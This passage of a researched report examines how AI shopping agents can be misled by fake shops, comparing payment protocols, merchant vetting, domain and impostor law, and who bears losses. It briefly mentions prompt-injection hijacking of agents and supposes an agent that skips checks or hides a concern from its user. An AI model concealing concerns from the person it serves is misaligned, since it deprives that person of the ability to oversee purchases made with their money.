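3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of that exact checkout.
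4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment mandate with the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the purchase mandate, its payment processor checks that the credential fits this checkout, and both issue signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the final checkout directly and the open mandates are unnecessary.

AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, and these steps protect the user well against an agent that overspends or changes the cart, but much less against a fake shop. The shop's signature proves that whoever holds its key offered these shoes for $89, but it doesn't prove that the key belongs to the brand. The shop also checks the purchase mandate, so an impostor would approve its own sale.

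AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and a more useful one would be a list of permitted sellers in the payment mandate. The company holding the card details could then refuse to release a credential for paying any other seller, though someone would still have to put the right seller on the list.

The Universal Commerce Protocol covers more of the shopping process. Unit 42 reports that Google introduced it on 11 January 2026 and that it is compatible with AP2. A participating shop publishes a file on its own domain describing what its checkout can do. An encrypted connection lets an agent confirm that the file came from that domain, but not that the domain belongs to the brand it appears to represent.

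OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. The agent sends the shop the items and delivery details, and the shop returns a checkout with prices. Once the user confirms, the payment company issues a token that only that shop can use, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time. The shop then charges the token and accepts or declines the order.

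| Scheme | What the shop learns about the buyer | What the agent learns about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved the agent | Nothing |
| AP2 | The user approved this purchase, or limits that allow it | The holder of the shop's key offered this checkout |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Depends on the payment method, which can include AP2 | The checkout belongs to this domain |
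| Agentic Commerce Protocol | It has a valid token for this sale | The platform has admitted the shop, if it vets sellers |

In the last row, the protection comes from the platform choosing which shops to admit, not from the protocol's messages. When OpenAI launched the scheme, shops had to apply to join.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026. In July, Lumar, which sells website analysis, found only early pilots of AP2 and no verified production use by an outside company. Visa has gone further. Its network rules require companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

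### Limits, merchant checks and refunds

A single-use card number with a spending limit reduces how much a user can lose to a fake shop, but doesn't make a loss less likely. If the limit is $120, the shop can take $120 but can't charge the card again or sell a working card number.

To accept cards, a shop normally needs an account with a payment company, which checks the business and its owners. That should exclude some criminals, but a fake shop may pass the check by using the name of an unrelated company, or send its sales through another merchant's account. The payment company mainly checks whether the business exists and is likely to cause losses, and may never compare the logo on the website with a trademark register.

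Even an accurate check of a company's legal name can mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a website certificate for it. At the time, some browsers displayed the company name from this type of certificate beside the address. The company was real, and registering it and getting the certificate cost about $177.

Verified mark certificates let email programs display a company's logo. They usually link a domain to a registered trademark, after an issuer has checked both. Shops could present agents with a similar certificate, which would come closer to settling the question that the payment schemes leave open. But many small shops have no registered trademark, and the agent would still have to decide how to treat them.

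If vetting fails, American law gives credit card users a reasonably good way to recover their money. As Goodwin explains, they can dispute a purchase that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. If the merchant has disappeared, its payment company usually has to cover the refund, which gives that company a financial reason to vet merchants carefully.

This right doesn't depend on proving that the agent exceeded its authority, so it is especially useful against impostors. The user must exercise it within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and it does little for a user who never notices the problem. Federal law provides no equivalent right for debit cards or bank transfers when goods don't arrive, although the card networks' own rules may help with debit cards. So for a first purchase from an unfamiliar shop, an agent should prefer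 a credit card to a bank transfer, even if the shop offers a discount for the transfer.

### Can the law take a fake name away?

A trademark owner can challenge a domain through the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which covers .com and many other endings. The owner has to show that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can cancel or transfer the domain, but can't award compensation. The copies of Russell & Bromley's website whose domains added "london" or "officials" to the brand's name look like easy cases.

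A decision typically takes about two months. Those copies were drawing hundreds of visitors a day from AI recommendations, and even 200 a day would add up to 12,000 in that time. A faster procedure, Uniform Rapid Suspension, can take a domain offline in about three weeks, but it requires clearer proof and is mainly for newer domain endings, such as .shop.

Cost is also a problem at scale. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these disputes, has long charged $1,500 for a complaint about one to five domains. At five domains per complaint, challenging the 105,000 active shops in the DoppelCart network would take 21,000 complaints and $31.5 million in filing fees, not counting lawyers' fees. A brand owner will usually do better to report a fake to its hosting company or domain registrar. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system,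 have required registrars to act on well-documented phishing. A shop that takes orders and never delivers may not count as phishing under those contracts.

The US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 lets a trademark owner sue someone who registers a similar domain in bad faith to profit from the mark. A court can award between $1,000 and $100,000 per domain. An owner who can't find the registrant can sometimes sue over the domain itself and ask the court to transfer it. An emergency order may take days, but a full case can take many months.

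Both procedures cover only domains, not the names of packages, tools or voice apps. They also require a trademark, and a package name that a language model invented usually isn't one. Nobody has standing to complain before an attacker registers such a name, so registries can do more about these names than courts can.

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a business, or falsely claiming a connection with one, in a way that matters to the transaction. The rule isn't limited to domain names, so it should also cover a fake tool or marketplace seller. The commission can sue for refunds and for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but it has to find the impostor first, and many are abroad. Because the rule is worded in terms of what the impostor does, it probably applies even when an agent makes the choice for the user,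 although no court seems to have decided this.

The commission seems unlikely to issue new American rules for agents soon. Chargeflow, which sells protection against card disputes, reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new AI-agent laws. He also warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame.

### Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster?

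*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) reports that "nobody has to" repay a user whose agent loses $10,000 through an unauthorised bet. That is too pessimistic for a credit card purchase from a fake shop, but it may be close to the truth for other payments.

For American debit cards and bank transfers, the main question is whether the user authorised the payment. Goodwin considers the law between customer and bank "largely settled". If a customer gives an agent the means to pay, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. The customer can limit this by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission. A white paper from CBA, the trade association for consumer banks, makes a similar argument, which favours the banks it represents.

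The lawyer Eliaszadeh is less certain, writing in *AI Agents Can Move Money* that a bank might have to treat the hijacking of an agent by prompt injection like the theft of credentials, but that no regulator or court has settled the question. Both views may be right, because they concern different cases. Someone who hijacks an agent takes over the user's authority to pay, while a fake shoe shop only persuades the agent to use that authority badly, so the shop's victims have a weaker claim that the payment was unauthorised.

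JPMorgan Chase has moved to block outside agents from operating customers' accounts directly, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that three large banks tightened their rules on third-party access and told customers they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes. California is now examining whether such terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

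The United Kingdom offers two routes to a refund. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, explains why a payment made by a deceived agent may qualify for neither. Under one, banks must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, but a customer can give consent in advance. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider freedom to choose whom to pay. A user who sends an agent shopping has given it that wider freedom, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorised.

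The second route, in force since October 2024, covers people who send a bank transfer because a fraudster tricked them. The rules apply only if the fraudster manipulated, deceived or persuaded "a consumer", and they don't address cases where the fraudster deceived only software. Card payments follow separate rules.

There is a good argument for extending the scheme to users whose agents are deceived. It already refunds people for payments they authorised, on the grounds that fraud had undermined their decision. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that the user of a deceived agent exercised no meaningful judgement at the time of payment, so refusing a refund would leave them worse off than someone who fell for the scam in person. The law firm Freshfields (2026) also suggests that regulators might use the scheme as a model for agents.

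However, a bank that has to refund every bad choice by an agent is insuring a product it didn't design. Users would have less reason to set careful limits, and the agent's maker would have less reason to improve the agent. Hogan Lovells also expects some customers to claim that their agent made a payment they hadn't authorised. Without a record of what the user asked for, a bank can't easily tell whether such a claim is honest.

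AP2's signed mandates would supply such a record, but it might not favour the user. If the user allowed the agent to buy the shoes from any shop for under $120, the mandates would show a valid approval and a payment within its limits. The evidence would be better if it also included what the agent knew about the shop. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) discusses an agent that chooses a fraudulent merchant and recommends keeping the information the agent relied on and any warning signs it encountered.

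The UK government consulted in July 2026 on whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Pinsent Masons notes there is no guidance on who is responsible if an agent pays the wrong merchant.

Companies can promise more than the law requires. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. The terms will determine whether a purchase from a convincing fake counts as erroneous, since the agent may have bought what the user requested.

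There is also a strong case for holding the agent's maker responsible. The maker chooses the model, the search tools and the warnings, and it can learn from losses across all its users, while each user sees only their own purchase. A rule that made the maker share the loss would give it a reason to fix the failures that ScamWorld found. But Ashfords warns that holding providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. A narrower rule might hold the maker liable only if its agent skipped a reasonable check or hid a concern from the user.

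### Should agents buy only from approved sellers?

The surest way to keep impostors out of an agent's options is to let it choose only from a closed catalogue. UpGuard, a security company, considers it very hard for an attacker to get into GitHub's registry of MCP servers, because the registry contains only official entries from established providers. It had 57 entries when UpGuard counted. Smithery, a more open marketplace, had more than 3,500 servers, but only 8% of a sample of 847 carried its "official" badge. An agent limited to servers with the badge would have excluded the other 92% of the sample, including many honest tools.

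Whether that is worth it depends heavily on how common impostors are. In the invented example from the first section, a million errands led to 3,000 losses. If a closed catalogue prevents 99% of them, or 2,970, and each loss is $120, it saves $356,400. If 5% of errands, or 50,000, need a seller that isn't in the catalogue, the saving is about $7 for each errand the agent can't complete. Many users would accept that if finding the shop themselves took only a few minutes.

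If impostors reached only one candidate set in 10,000, there would be 15 losses to begin with. The saving would fall to less than four cents per failed errand, and almost nobody would accept such a catalogue for the money alone.

That calculation leaves out the effect on sellers. A new shoemaker that can't get into the catalogue can't sell to agents, so it may lack the sales record it needs to get in. The catalogue's owner could also charge high fees or favour its own products. But an open market where agents often meet fakes may hurt new sellers too, because cautious agents will prefer names they already know.

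Approval also has to be reliable, because agents may stop checking for impostors once they are inside the catalogue. Amazon's reviewers approved voice apps from researchers posing as Microsoft and Samsung. A similar mistake in a catalogue that every agent trusted could do more harm than a fake shop on the open web.

A company can also keep its catalogue open and impose stricter conditions on sellers it doesn't know. Goodwin recommends pausing for the user's confirmation when a merchant is unusual. The agent could also set a lower spending limit or insist on a credit card, or the payment company could hold the money until the goods arrive. An honest new shop might then wait ten days for its $89, which would hurt a small business, but much less than being excluded. A fake shop that sent nothing would earn nothing, so some would probably start mailing something cheap to get a delivery record.
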